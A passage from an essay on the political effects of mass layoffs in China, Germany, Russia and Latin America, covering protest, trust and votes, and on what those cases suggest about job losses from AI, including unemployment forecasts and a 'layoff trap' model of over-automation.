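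The blockade suited people without a workplace to strike at, because it let them stop other people's business. It spread to the oil towns of Salta in the north and then to the outskirts of Buenos Aires, where most of the unemployed had never worked for YPF. The national government often responded with temporary public jobs, and in many places the organisations of the unemployed, known as *piqueteros*, came to control who got the jobs. A group that blocked a road could win jobs for its members and so attract more members for the next blockade. By 2002, after an economic collapse, a new benefit for unemployed heads of household reached about two million people.

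The governments of Bolivia and Argentina counted the absence of large strikes soon after the layoffs as a success. Unrest began elsewhere, ten or more years later in Bolivia and about four years later in Argentina, when severance pay had run out and no other work had replaced the old jobs.

### Russia: unpaid and mostly quiet

Many Russian firms in the 1990s kept surplus workers on the books but did not pay them, sometimes for months, or paid them in goods such as crockery or vodka. By 1998 more than half of Russian workers were owed back wages. Coal miners blocked the Trans-Siberian railway that spring and teachers went on strike repeatedly, but most unpaid workers did neither.

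Debra Javeline, in *Protest and the Politics of Blame* (2003), used a survey of about 2,000 Russians to find out why. An unpaid worker could blame the factory director, the regional governor, President Yeltsin, parliament, foreign lenders or customers who had not paid the factory, and each of these could blame another. Javeline found that people who blamed a specific culprit were more likely to protest than people who blamed everyone or could not say who was responsible. Protest takes time and carries risks, and it makes little sense to people who don't know whom to target.

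The survey cannot fully establish whether people had decided whom to blame before they joined a protest, because protesters also hear speeches telling them whom to blame. Other factors also discouraged Russians from protesting. Unpaid workers still had a job, often got a flat or a kindergarten place through it, and could lose any chance of receiving their back pay if they left. Many also grew their own food or had a second income.

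Even so, blame helps explain the contrast with China, where state workers with similar arrears protested in large numbers. In Liaoyang, workers knew the director's name, where his children studied and which trucks had taken the ore from the warehouse. Having a local culprit they could identify made workers more likely to protest and kept their protests aimed at the city instead of Beijing.

### What raises and lowers the risk

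The risk of protest is highest where laid-off people live close together and most of them worked for one employer, as in Daqing or Cutral Có. Encouraging them to move lowers the risk there, but they need jobs where they move. If they end up close together again without work, this only postpones the problem.

The strongest unions can cause the most disruption, as the British miners' strike showed, and they are most dangerous to a government before the layoffs, while their members can still stop production. But a union can also negotiate a deal and persuade its members to accept it, as the German miners' union did in 1997. China's government avoided a national labour movement by banning independent unions, but that left it with nobody to bargain with, and it paid for a large police force instead.

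Even fairly well-paid people may protest when a promise to them is broken. The Daqing workers had received many times what laid-off workers elsewhere got, but they still marched over later cuts. A government should promise only what it can fund, and put the money where neither the employor nor the next administration can reduce it. Protest may eventually weaken if the promise stays broken for long enough, but the people who relied on it still lose out. For *Victory and Defeat*, Li (2016) interviewed 53 retired workers at a steel plant in Sichuan who had once won concessions by appealing to the socialist bargain of lifelong security in return for obedience. After the mid-1990s, officials no longer felt bound by that bargain. The retirees then turned to the law, but it favoured the company and they lost again.

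Officials can quiet protest by spreading the blame as widely as it was spread in Russia, but the workers remain unpaid, so the absence of protest is poor evidence that a government has treated people well. It is better to have outside auditors value the enterprise and publish the accounts before anyone votes on closing it, which removes the opportunity for wrongdoing.

Prompt payment is the measure a government controls most directly. Liaoyang's leaders found money for wages within a day of a mass march, after nearly four years of petitions had produced nothing, so every worker in the city could conclude that marching worked better than petitioning. Argentina's government also rewarded protest when it handed out jobs at roadblocks. People have much less to gain from blocking a road when payments arrive on a fixed date, under a rule that applies equally whether or not their town protests.

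## Judging the effect on votes and trust

Most laid-off workers never protested, so protest counts are a poor measure of what they came to think of their governments. Surveys and election results are better because they also cover people who didn't protest. They suggest that mass layoffs can lower trust for decades and shift votes between parties. There is much less evidence that layoffs usually bring down political systems.

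### Trust in China's hardest-hit counties

Lan and Zhu combined firms' layoff figures with nationally representative surveys and found a lasting loss of trust in the Chinese counties hardest hit by layoffs. People in those counties were also more likely to take part in protests, petitions and similar challenges to authority.

Lost income cannot be the whole reason, since even laid-off workers who later prospered remained distrustful. Lan and Zhu offer three explanations, which they think worked together. Well-connected insiders got rich from the sale of state enterprises. The state broke its promise of lifelong security. And people worried about what was happening to society even if they were doing well themselves, a worry they call "sociotropic anxiety".

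The first of these grievances persists. After Zhu Rongji, the premier who drove the layoffs, died in 2026, many commentators praised his reforms. The essayist Hu Ping replied in *Zhu Rongji's State-Owned Enterprise Reform and the Privatization of the Powerful* (2026), arguing that nobody can judge Zhu apart from China's economic reforms as a whole.

An earlier thesis on the same layoffs, *The Political Cost of Market-Oriented Reforms* (Lan, 2022), found lower trust in local government, which fits laid-off workers' protests against city officials and factory directors. The distrust had also passed to the next generation, most of whom had never held a state job. Lan's tests pointed to corruption and the broken socialist promise as the likely causes, rather than economic self-interest.

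The effect of the layoffs on trust is hard to separate from the effect of where they happened. Counties with many layoffs had many failing enterprises, and people there might have trusted their officials less anyway. This is difficult to check because few surveys measured political trust in China before 1997. Worse public services could also have lowered trust. Xu and Xu's *Business Environment after SOE Reforms* found that cities with higher unemployment during the reforms spent less on education, health care and other services. Those cities also had fewer foreign firms after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Their residents became more hostile to Western countries, though not to Russia. Xu and Xu conclude that many residents blamed foreign competition for their troubles, so some of the anger was directed at people who had not ordered the layoffs.

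### East Germans who lost their jobs

The economist Kim Leonie Kellermann, in *Trust we lost*, compared individuals instead of counties. She used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same people every year, to identify those who were living in East Germany between 1989 and 1994 and lost a job through a layoff or closure between July 1990 and December 1994. They made up about a fifth of her sample. Using data from 1995 onwards, she compared them with other East Germans, adjusting for age, sex, education, income, marital status, current unemployment and where they lived.

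Her measure of trust differs from Lan and Zhu's. The German survey asked whether people in general can be trusted, so her result is not direct evidence about trust in government.

The table below gives the differences in percentage points between those who lost jobs and those who did not. The margins of error are for 95% confidence and allow for the same person answering in several years. The last column comes from Kellermann's check of East Germans who lost jobs between 2000 and 2004, long after the Treuhand had closed.

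| Outcome | Lost a job in 1990–94 | Margin of error | Lost a job in 2000–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts people in general | −7.0 | −13.5 to −0.5 | +2.1 |
| Is interested in politics | −3.2 | −6.9 to +0.5 | −3.4 |
| Prefers a far-left or far-right party | +2.4 | +0.2 to +4.6 | −0.3 |
| Prefers no party | +3.3 | −0.4 to +7.0 | +4.3 |

Kellermann found no clear effect for the later job losses and takes this as evidence that the Treuhand layoffs were especially damaging. That inference is reasonable for trust and for support for radical parties. But for political interest and for supporting no party, the later estimates are as large as the original ones, though less precise, so any job loss may affect these two outcomes, whoever causes it.

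Her better evidence comes from East Germans whom the survey had interviewed before they lost their jobs. Between 1991 and 1995, losing a job lowered their political interest slightly, by 0.05 on a four-point scale, and made them about 3 percentage points more likely to support no party. West Germans who were laid off in the same years showed no such change. This fits the idea that East Germans blamed politicians because a public agency had ended their jobs, but West Germans could also find new work more easily, which may explain the difference.

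The gap in political interest was small in the early 1990s and grew from the early 2000s. The gap in trust was clear in 2003 and 2008 but not in 2013 or 2018, so the "30 years" in Kellermann's summary fits the whole period she studied better than it fits the trust result. If the shock of dismissal were the only cause, the effect should have been largest at the start. People may instead have judged the layoffs by what followed. Chancellor Kohl had promised "flourishing landscapes" within a few years, and many easterners were still waiting for them a decade later.

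Other patterns in the data also suggest disappointment. The effects on trust and political interest came from people who stayed in the East. They were stronger among those who had told interviewers in June 1990 that they were satisfied with East Germany's social security, and in better-off households, which had more to lose. Kellermann concludes that people feared for their income and status.

The explanations for both countries include a broken promise. But East Germans had a continuing reason to be disappointed, because their economy still lags behind the West's, while many laid-off Chinese workers remained distrustful even though they grew richer. A government therefore can't count on later growth to restore trust. Economics Observatory cites research that found economic insecurity during reunification still lowers East Germans' satisfaction with democracy, which is the closest German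 match to Lan and Zhu's finding.

### The Treuhand and the AfD

The AfD, a far-right party founded in 2013, is far stronger in eastern Germany than in the west, and its politicians often bring up the Treuhand. But the election results mostly don't support the idea that the layoffs created its voters.

Kellermann compared Treuhand job losses in eastern municipalities with their votes in federal elections from 1994 to 2021. Where the Treuhand had cut 10 more jobs per 100 residents, far-left parties won about 1.6 percentage points more of the vote, established parties 1.2 points less, and far-right parties 0.4 points less. Most of these elections took place before the AfD existed, but she reports that the pattern did not change significantly from one election to the next.

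*Privatizations Spark Socialist Backlash* (Hager, Hennicke and colleagues, 2022) also found a move to the left, but the researchers doubt that job losses caused it. The Treuhand sold 57% of its firms to private buyers, closed 28% and returned 15% to owners whom the Nazis or the communists had expropriated. The researchers calculated these shares for each municipality and tracked its vote for the PDS, the successor to East Germany's ruling party. Because they compared each municipality with itself over time, long-standing differences in political loyalty between places could not produce the result.

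Between 1990 and 1994, the PDS vote grew more in municipalities where the Treuhand had sold or closed more firms and returned fewer. The effect was modest. Where the share of firms sold was one standard deviation higher, the PDS vote grew by about 0.6 percentage points more, while the party's vote across the east rose from 11% to nearly 20%. The effect had disappeared by 1998.

Hager and colleagues tested several explanations for the effect. It was no larger in municipalities with above-average job losses, or around Halle, where the local Treuhand branch was notorious for corruption. Selling a firm to its own eastern managers had no effect on the PDS vote. The researchers conclude that voters resented sales to westerners because these seemed to disprove the claim that capitalism rewards effort.

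Closures complicate this explanation because they raised the PDS vote almost as much as sales did, even though a closed firm has no western owner to resent. The researchers' best answer is that many easterners, like the miners at Bischofferode, believed the Treuhand closed good firms to protect western competitors. Managers also mostly bought small firms, so fewer voters would have noticed those sales.

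The two German studies reach different conclusions about job loss partly because they test different things. Kellermann tests whether places with more job losses voted differently. Hager and his co-authors test whether job losses strengthened the effect of selling firms, and losses could change votes without strengthening that effect. They also found that a first spell of unemployment did not make individuals more likely to support the PDS, which is harder to reconcile with Kellermann's result.

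In Germany's 2025 federal election, age was the county characteristic most strongly linked to the AfD's vote. Fratzscher (2026), in *Sachsen-Anhalt zeigt das AfD-Paradox*, found that eight county characteristics, including income, education, age and immigration, accounted for about 85% of the regional differences in the party's vote. Where the share of people over 60 was one standard deviation higher, the AfD's vote was about 2.3 percentage points higher. Income and unemployment mattered less, and the eight characteristics did not fully explain the gap between East and West. Fratzscher suspects that history explains part of the rest.

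The layoffs could still have affected the vote through age. Young people left eastern towns after the factories closed, so those towns are older now. A calculation that holds age constant would then remove part of the layoffs' effect. The Treuhand closed nothing in the west, however, so it cannot explain the AfD's rise there. The party doubled its national share in 2025 and, as openDemocracy points out, made substantial gains in the west.

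### Robots, imports and elections

Job losses from robots and imports have shifted votes. This happened even though no agency announces how many jobs will be lost, so voters have to work out for themselves whom to blame.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They could not simply look at people's current jobs, because a welder whom a robot had replaced might by then be driving a van. They estimated instead which jobs each person would probably have had, given their age, sex, education and region, and calculated:

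exposure = (p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₙaₙ) × r

Here p₁ is the person's chance of working in the first occupation, a₁ is how easily machines can do that work, and r is the pace at which the country was installing robots. Suppose a man who left school early is equally likely to work in an occupation that scores 0.8 or one that scores 0.2, so his sum is 0.5. A graduate with a 10% chance of the first job and a 90% chance of the second has a sum of 0.26. If the country installs robots twice as fast, the gap between the two men's exposure doubles, and the researchers can check whether the difference in their votes grows too.

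People more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right. They also reported more economic distress and dissatisfaction with politics. These two patterns disappeared when the researchers compared regions rather than individuals, because a single town contains both winners and losers from automation. The main weakness is that less-educated men may favour the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots, and those reasons may have grown stronger over the same years. The result held when the researchers adjusted for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism, fear of losing status and exposure to trade, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

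Imports from China had similar effects. Colantone and Stanig (2018), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, found that western European regions with more import competition moved towards nationalist and radical-right parties. In the United States, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, compared areas whose industries competed closely with Chinese factories to other areas. To separate the effect of China's growth from that of local decline, they used Chinese exports to other rich countries to predict which areas would face the most competition.

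Areas with more import competition moved towards Republican presidential candidates and became more likely to elect a Republican to Congress. Majority-white counties became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while majority-minority counties became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Both kinds of county became less likely to elect moderate Democrats.

The same economists calculated that if Chinese imports had grown half as fast, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and the presidency in 2016. The effect on votes need not have been large, because Donald Trump won the three states by about 78,000 votes in total. Anything that moved a small fraction of voters could have changed the result.

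Job losses can help the left as well as the right. *Does Trade Liberalization with China Influence U.S. Elections?* (Che, Lu and colleagues, 2016) found that counties facing more Chinese competition moved towards Democrats in congressional elections after 2000, when Democrats in Congress were more willing than Republicans to restrict imports and help displaced workers. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's study of announced layoffs also found that votes moved from Republicans to Democrats. In East Germany, the PDS was the obvious alternative in 1994 and gained votes. Voters seem to turn to whichever party offers a convincing answer to their loss, and that party can change from one decade to the next.

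### Does compensation change votes?

Trade Adjustment Assistance is the best test of compensation in a democracy, because the US government approved some displaced workers and rejected others. *Costly Jobs* (Margalit, 2011) studied the change in the president's vote between 2000 and 2004. Voters punished the incumbent more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses, but less so where the government had approved more of the affected workers for help.

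Ritchie and You (2021), in *Trump and Trade*, asked the same question about the 2016 election, when Trump campaigned against trade agreements, and found that the programme reduced support for him. If so, compensation can protect a sitting president and also weaken the appeal of a candidate who promises to bring the old jobs back.

Who gets help can bias this kind of comparison, because unions often file the petitions and places with active unions may vote differently anyway. The programme was small and many eligible workers never used it, so its effect on votes is surprising. Perhaps an approved petition showed people that the government had noticed the job losses. The programme may also have influenced families and colleagues, who saw that a laid-off worker had some income and a course to attend.

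Trust seems harder to win with money. Eastern Germans who lost their jobs became more distrustful of others despite huge transfers from western Germany. In China, trust stayed low in the counties with the most layoffs despite the redistribution that Zhu traced to the layoffs. It might have fallen further without the money. But if people mainly resented the theft of factories and the broken promise of lifelong work, as Lan and Zhu believe, payments could have only a limited effect because they could undo neither.

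### Why votes can move more than jobs

The votes of displaced workers alone are often too few to change an election much. In Kellermann's sample about a fifth of East Germans lost a job in the Treuhand years, and this made them 2.4 points more likely to prefer a radical party. Across all East Germans that comes to:

0.2 × 2.4 ≈ 0.5 percentage points

In 2021 the far-left Die Linke and the AfD together won about 31% of the vote in eastern Germany. Any larger political effect has to come from people who kept their jobs.

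Most voters don't follow national statistics closely, so they rely on what they see around them. Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg (2014), in *Mecro-Economic Voting*, asked Americans to estimate the unemployment rate. People gave higher estimates when unemployment was higher among people similar to themselves, and these estimates correlated with how they voted. "Mecro" refers to a middle position between voting on one's own finances and voting on the national economy.

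Suppose 3,000 people lose their jobs in a city with 100,000 voters. If one in ten of them changes party, that moves 300 votes. Suppose each of the 3,000 also has ten relatives, friends or former colleagues who still have jobs but take the loss as a warning. If one in fifty of those people changes party, that moves another 600 votes, twice as many as among the people who lost their jobs.

Which people count as similar depends on more than where they live. Baccini and Weymouth (2021) found in *Gone for Good* that in places with many manufacturing layoffs, white Americans became more likely to vote for Republican challengers, while Black Americans became more likely to vote for Democrats. In surveys, white respondents were also more likely to see local factory losses as a sign of national decline. A factory closure can therefore shift two neighbours' votes in opposite directions, so the change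 in a county's total vote will understate how many people the closure affected.

The evidence from East Germany is weaker. Kellermann studied people who had kept their jobs but lived in counties with heavy losses. They were slightly less interested in politics and more likely to have no party, but they were no less trusting and no more likely to prefer a radical party. Seeing neighbours lose work did not have the same effect as losing it oneself. However, almost everyone in the East knew someone who had been laid off, so comparing counties may miss a reaction the whole region shared.

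### Lasting distrust without collapse

*From Hierarchy to Competition*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, describes political trust in China as consistently high, and higher for the central government than for local authorities. People in a one-party state may tell interviewers what seems safe, so the reported level is doubtful. The difference in trust between counties is more informative, unless people are more afraid to answer honestly in some counties than in others. On this evidence, the layoffs reduced goodwill toward the Communist Party in some places but did not threaten its hold on power.

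Elected governments did not usually fall either. Kohl's coalition won the federal election of October 1994, shortly before the Treuhand closed, although his party and its liberal partner did worse where more jobs had been lost. Britain's Conservatives won two more elections after the miners' strike. Successors to the old communist parties returned to office in Poland in 1993 and Hungary in 1994, but they did so through elections and kept the market economy. Communist rule in eastern Europe collapsed before the mass layoffs began, so the layoffs cannot have caused the collapse.

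Bolivia, where blockades later forced out two presidents, comes closest to a counterexample, but even there an election settled who would govern next.

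## Testing whether these lessons apply to AI

In the six cases, governments cut jobs mostly in industries that were losing money. Private firms will make most of the decisions about AI, and many of those firms are profitable. Lessons from Shenyang or the Ruhr that depend on the government making the decisions will therefore be of little use.

### Who decides, who loses and who can pay

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, *The AI Layoff Trap*, 2026). No ministry had given Block a layoff quota, and no ministry could have told its staff years ahead when their jobs would end.

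Governments may find it easier to influence AI developers than employers, because there are far fewer developers. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, writes that the supplier of a robot's software controls what the robot can do, while the effects on jobs appear in workplaces that the supplier does not run. Liu adds that machines often take over tasks before they eliminate jobs. Warehouse robots may carry goods while people still pick and pack them, so hours or pay can fall while the number of jobs stays the same.

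Miners and machinists lost their jobs in large groups, often in towns with few other employers. AI mainly threatens office work, which is spread across the economy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which published the interview, reports that he and others fear employers would first stop creating new posts, then stop replacing people who leave, and only then replace their existing staff. Many of the first people affected would therefore be young people looking for their first job.

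China asked failing enterprises to pay a third of their workers' allowances, but a firm that automates successfully has lower costs, so the money to compensate people should exist. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. In the extreme scenario, output is 32% higher than it would be without AI and income from capital is 81% higher, but total wages are only 0.5% higher. A government that mainly taxes wages would collect little of this gain, and most countries have no large AI company to tax.

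Amodei suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on what AI companies earn when people use their models. Axios wrote that this could raise trillions of dollars. For the tax to raise $1 trillion a year, AI companies would need about $33 trillion in annual revenue from their models, roughly what the US economy produces in a year. They would need $2.8 trillion in revenue for the tax to raise $84 billion, the amount that would fully compensate one million displaced workers in a good labour market.

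The least certain part of the comparison is where displaced workers would find new jobs. Chinese workers turned to a fast-growing private sector, and East Germans could move west. Korinek and colleagues assume that displaced office workers will look for jobs that AI does not directly affect, such as building or personal care. In their extreme scenario, higher demand for workers raises wages in those jobs to 34% above what they would be without AI. But in normal times, only about 10% of unemployed managers and professionals who find work leave office occupations. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could threaten the manual jobs too.

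### Comparing the speed

Comparing Amodei's forecast with the layoffs in China and East Germany requires converting it into people per year. The US labour force is about 170 million people, of whom 4.1%, or 7 million, were unemployed in October 2026. At 10% unemployment, 17 million people would be out of work, 10 million more than now, and at 20% it would be 34 million, or 27 million more. The table spreads these increases over five years, the slowest pace the forecast allows.

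| Case | What the figure counts | Starting base | Total | Per year | Share of base per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1998–2003 | state-enterprise workers laid off | 202 million urban jobs | 28.2 million | 4.7 million | 2.3% |
| East Germany, 1989–93 | net fall in employment | 9.7 million jobs | 3.4 million | 850,000 | 8.8% |
| US at 10% unemployment | additional unemployed | 170 million in the labour force | 10 million | 2 million | 1.2% |
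| US at 20% unemployment | additional unemployed | 170 million in the labour force | 27 million | 5.4 million | 3.2% |

The Chinese row uses the government's count. Adding workers from collective enterprises would bring the total to about 41 million and the rate to 3.4% a year, while including China's farmers in the base would make the rate far lower. The East German row includes people who retired or moved west.

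On these figures, even a rise to 20% unemployment would be much slower than the East German collapse and about as fast as China's layoffs. But unemployment has hardly changed since Amodei spoke. To reach his range by May 2030, it would now have to rise by 1.7 to 4.5 percentage points a year.

The rows also differ in what they measure, since the Chinese row counts layoffs over six years and Amodei's percentage counts people out of work at one moment. Unemployment would stay 10 million higher if employers displaced 20 million people a year and each took six months to find a job, or if they displaced 5 million a year and each took two years. The American figures are therefore minimums for the number of people affected.

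Unemployment rates make a fairer comparison. Feng and colleagues estimate that unemployment among established residents of Chinese cities averaged about 10% in 2002–09. In East Germany in 1993, about one in seven people in the labour force was registered as unemployed, not counting those on short-time work or in public job schemes. Unemployment in Amodei's range would put the whole United States in a similar position.

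Unemployment could get there without any extra layoffs. In 2010–19, according to figures that Korinek and colleagues give for office and other workers, about 1.2% of employed Americans became unemployed each month and 22% of the unemployed found a job. If both rates stay constant, unemployment settles at:

1.2 / (1.2 + 22) ≈ 5.2%

If employers hired so much less that only 11% of the unemployed found a job each month, it would settle at:

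1.2 / (1.2 + 11) ≈ 9.8%

This leaves out people who enter or leave the labour force. Even so, a government that watched only layoffs could miss a crisis of the size Amodei described.

### What forecasters expect

Amodei repeated his warning in an essay in January 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that by May Amodei was changing his account of white-collar job loss. In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. McCrory was describing the past and Amodei the future, so both could be right, although Fortune (2026) described a sharp tension between their statements.

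Other forecasts are mostly much lower:

| Forecast | Date | Assumed AI progress | US unemployment in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | May 2025 | what he expected | 10–20%, possibly earlier |
| Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey | October 2025 – February 2026 | what each expected | about 5% |
| The same economists | the same | rapid | 6% |
| Korinek and colleagues | September 2026 | modest, substantial or extreme change | 3.9%, 4.6% or 11.9% |

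*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public on how likely three levels of AI ability were by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all jobs that take five days, and in the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

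The economists expected even rapid AI progress to have limited effects by 2030. Their reasons included the decades businesses took to make good use of electricity and computers, and shortages of power and chips. But their median forecast of 6% unemployment leaves out people who stop looking for work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that, in the rapid scenario, the median economist also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% to 59.1% by 2030. Together, the two medians imply that the share of adults with a job would fall from about 60% to 55.6%. Among 270 million adults, that is about 12 million fewer people in work, though some of them would have retired anyway.

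AI has improved quickly since these forecasts. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. This length was about an hour in March 2025, shortly before Amodei's interview. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours for public models, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months, which implies a five- or sixfold increase since the survey closed in February. The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues are only a few months old, so less has changed since then.

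In software, AI has therefore passed the survey's slow scenario for 2030. It has not met the moderate scenario, which requires success on almost all five-day jobs at a human's cost and reliability. At the current pace, models will complete half of such jobs by early 2027. Robots are further behind. Liu describes those that run on general AI models as still largely in research, pilot projects or early commercial use.

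The economists' doubts about AI's effect on employment have held up better than their doubts about its capabilities. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of how very capable AI would affect it, not of how soon such AI would arrive. Faster technical progress alone may therefore not settle the disagreement.

Flat unemployment in late 2026 does not settle the question either, because the three scenarios modelled by Korinek and colleagues hardly differ until after 2027. The extreme scenario assumes that by 2030 people use AI for 60% of the work it can do, compared with about 10% in 2026, and that AI creates no new tasks for people. Nearly 18% of office workers are then unemployed. The researchers attach no probabilities to their scenarios. McCrory co-wrote the paper, which an institute at Anthropic published. A cautious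 government could treat unemployment of 5–6% as more likely and still prepare for 12%. Amodei's figure of 20% is well above any other forecast.

### The layoff trap

A firm that lays people off also takes customers away from other firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas built a mathematical model to test whether firms that understand this would hold back from layoffs, and concluded that they would not.

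Suppose seven identical firms compete, and each pays $100 for a job that AI could do for $30. A firm that automates the job saves $70. The laid-off worker makes up 30% of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, so the worker's income falls by $70. Workers spend half their income on these firms' products, so the seven firms together lose $35 in sales. The firm that made the cut loses only a seventh of that, or $5. It gains $65 from a layoff that is worth only $35 to the seven firms as a group.

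Some jobs are harder to automate than others. In this example, the extra cost of fitting AI into the work rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to $100 for the hardest. Each firm keeps automating until this cost uses up its own gain, which happens at 65% of its jobs. If the firms could decide together, they would stop at 35%. The general formula for the difference is:

excess automation = ℓ × (1 − 1/N) / k

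Here ℓ is the sales lost per automated job ($35), N is the number of firms (7) and k is the extra cost for the hardest job ($100). That gives 0.30, or 30% of all jobs.

The extra layoffs hurt both firms and workers. With 65% of jobs automated, each firm earns $1.60 more per original job than if nobody had automated, but with 35% automated it would earn $6.10 more. Workers' income falls by 45.5% at the higher level, compared with 24.5% at the lower one. A firm that held back alone would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and it would give up its own savings. A voluntary agreement would fail because every member would gain by breaking it.

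More competitors make the problem worse, since each bears a smaller share of the lost sales. More productive AI also makes it worse, because each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals, but none gains any when they all try. A single owner of all seven firms would bear the whole loss and stop at 35%. A government that owns an industry is in roughly that position, which removes this reason for cutting too much but leaves others. China's ministries still set quotas that made healthy enterprises lay off workers they needed.

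Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated job equal to the sales its rivals lose, $30 in the example. The firm's gain then falls from $65 to $35, so it stops automating at the level best for the group. A tax on profits would not have this effect, because it takes the same share whatever the firm decides. A universal basic income would not either, because it supports spending equally whether or not the firm lays anyone off. Retraining and wage insurance reduce the problem by replacing more of the lost income, and the tax could pay for them.

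The result depends on laid-off workers losing income. If they recovered all of it, firms would no longer automate too much, and if they found better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. This assumption matters less than it might seem, since in the example firms would still automate 61% of jobs if owners spent half their profits on those products.

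More importantly, nothing else in the model makes up for the lost spending. In a real economy, a central bank can cut interest rates when spending falls. If it kept total spending steady, one firm's layoffs would no longer reduce its rivals' sales, and the trap would disappear. There would still be layoffs, because firms in the example would then automate 70% of jobs, which would be best for profits but not for workers. Central banks rarely offset a fall in spending completely, so the trap could still exist in a weaker form.

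There is no sign yet that this mechanism is operating. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe it as a vulnerability rather than a current crisis, and suggest looking for industries where profits fall while firms lay off many people. The tax would also be hard to apply. An established insurer can report how many clerks it has replaced, but a new insurer that never employed any has no earlier number for comparison. The model supports replacing lost incomes quickly more strongly than it supports any particular tax rate. It also includes the effect of layoffs on spending, which Korinek and colleagues leave out of their scenarios, so they may underestimate unemployment in the extreme case.

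### The comparison with Chinese imports

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI is following the pattern of Chinese imports after 2001, and he regards this as good news. Cheap parts from China helped American manufacturers raise real output by 50% between 2001 and 2024, and national unemployment stayed low. He expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys too (Rogelberg 2026, *The gains will be substantial*). His example is radiology, where AI has automated part of the work while the number of American radiologists has grown by about 10% in a decade.

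The import shock was slow compared with the state-managed layoffs. Rogelberg attributes 59.3% of the factory jobs lost between 2001 and 2019 to Chinese competition. On the highest reading of her figures, that is 4 million jobs, or about 220,000 a year, less than 0.2% of the US labour force. The shock still did enough damage in the areas that competed with Chinese factories to change how they voted. Slok's national averages are accurate, but they don't show where people lost most.

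David Autor, one of the economists who named the "China shock", thinks AI will affect firms differently. Competition from imports only hurt American firms, because it forced them to charge less, but he expects AI to raise many firms' productivity even while it displaces their workers. A furniture factory that closed because of imports had little money for severance, but an insurer that replaces its claims staff with AI may become more profitable. This makes it more reasonable to ask employers to help pay for supporting the workers they displace.

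Autor also expects AI to affect particular functions within firms rather than particular industries or regions. The losses may still be uneven across regions. According to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay on how voters might react to AI, five states account for about half of American use of Anthropic's Claude models but only 38% of working-age people. But heavy use does not always lead to job loss, and displaced workers have more alternatives in large cities than in a factory town. The essay also cites Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla's argument that jobs combining many tasks are harder to automate, so simpler jobs elsewhere could disappear first.

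Trade Adjustment Assistance would be hard to copy for AI. Its investigators had to decide whether imports had caused a group of workers to lose their jobs, which was feasible when a factory closed and its customers had switched to foreign suppliers. It would be much harder to show that AI was the reason a law firm hired six graduates instead of ten. The essay calls the China shock a smaller version of what AI companies predict, in which people lose work while the economy grows. The comparison is therefore more useful for predicting how voters will react than for designing aid.

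### Which lessons still apply

The cases' lessons about counting displaced people and paying them benefits apply to AI almost unchanged, because they concern what those people need rather than who dismissed them. The American unemployment rate could miss graduates who stop looking for work, much as China's missed laid-off workers. The state should also pay benefits directly, because even a rich employer owes no benefits to people it never hired.

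Policies for finding people new work apply only in part, because most of them need employers with vacancies. If AI spreads through office work while other jobs grow, retraining people for those jobs could help, as Trade Adjustment Assistance did for some factory workers. If robots improve as quickly as software has, there may be few such jobs.

A government also has only partial control over the pace of job loss. Germany set an end date for subsidised coal mining, but a government cannot set one for bookkeeping jobs. It can require longer notice, tax automation or restrict the AI systems themselves, but these measures also delay the benefits of AI. It cannot be sure whom to protect, either. When the economists in the survey predicted which occupations would grow by 2030, their answers were unrelated to a standard measure of how much of each occupation's work AI could do.

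People who lose their jobs to AI may also put less pressure on governments. Zhu's threat-driven redistribution worked for Chinese state workers partly because they had worked and lived together, unlike scattered office workers. In a democracy, office workers can still vote, so politicians have a reason to help them even if they never protest.

The German method of paying people until their pensions begin fails for the young, since a 23-year-old would need more than forty years of support. Severance and wage insurance fail too, because someone who has never had a job has no years of service and no former wage to compare with a new one. Of the Chinese measures, expanding university places did the most for this group, but it mainly postponed the search for work. Subsidies for first jobs would address the problem more directly, but none of the six governments tried them on a large scale, so the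 cases offer little evidence on whether they would work.

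## How China is handling job loss from AI

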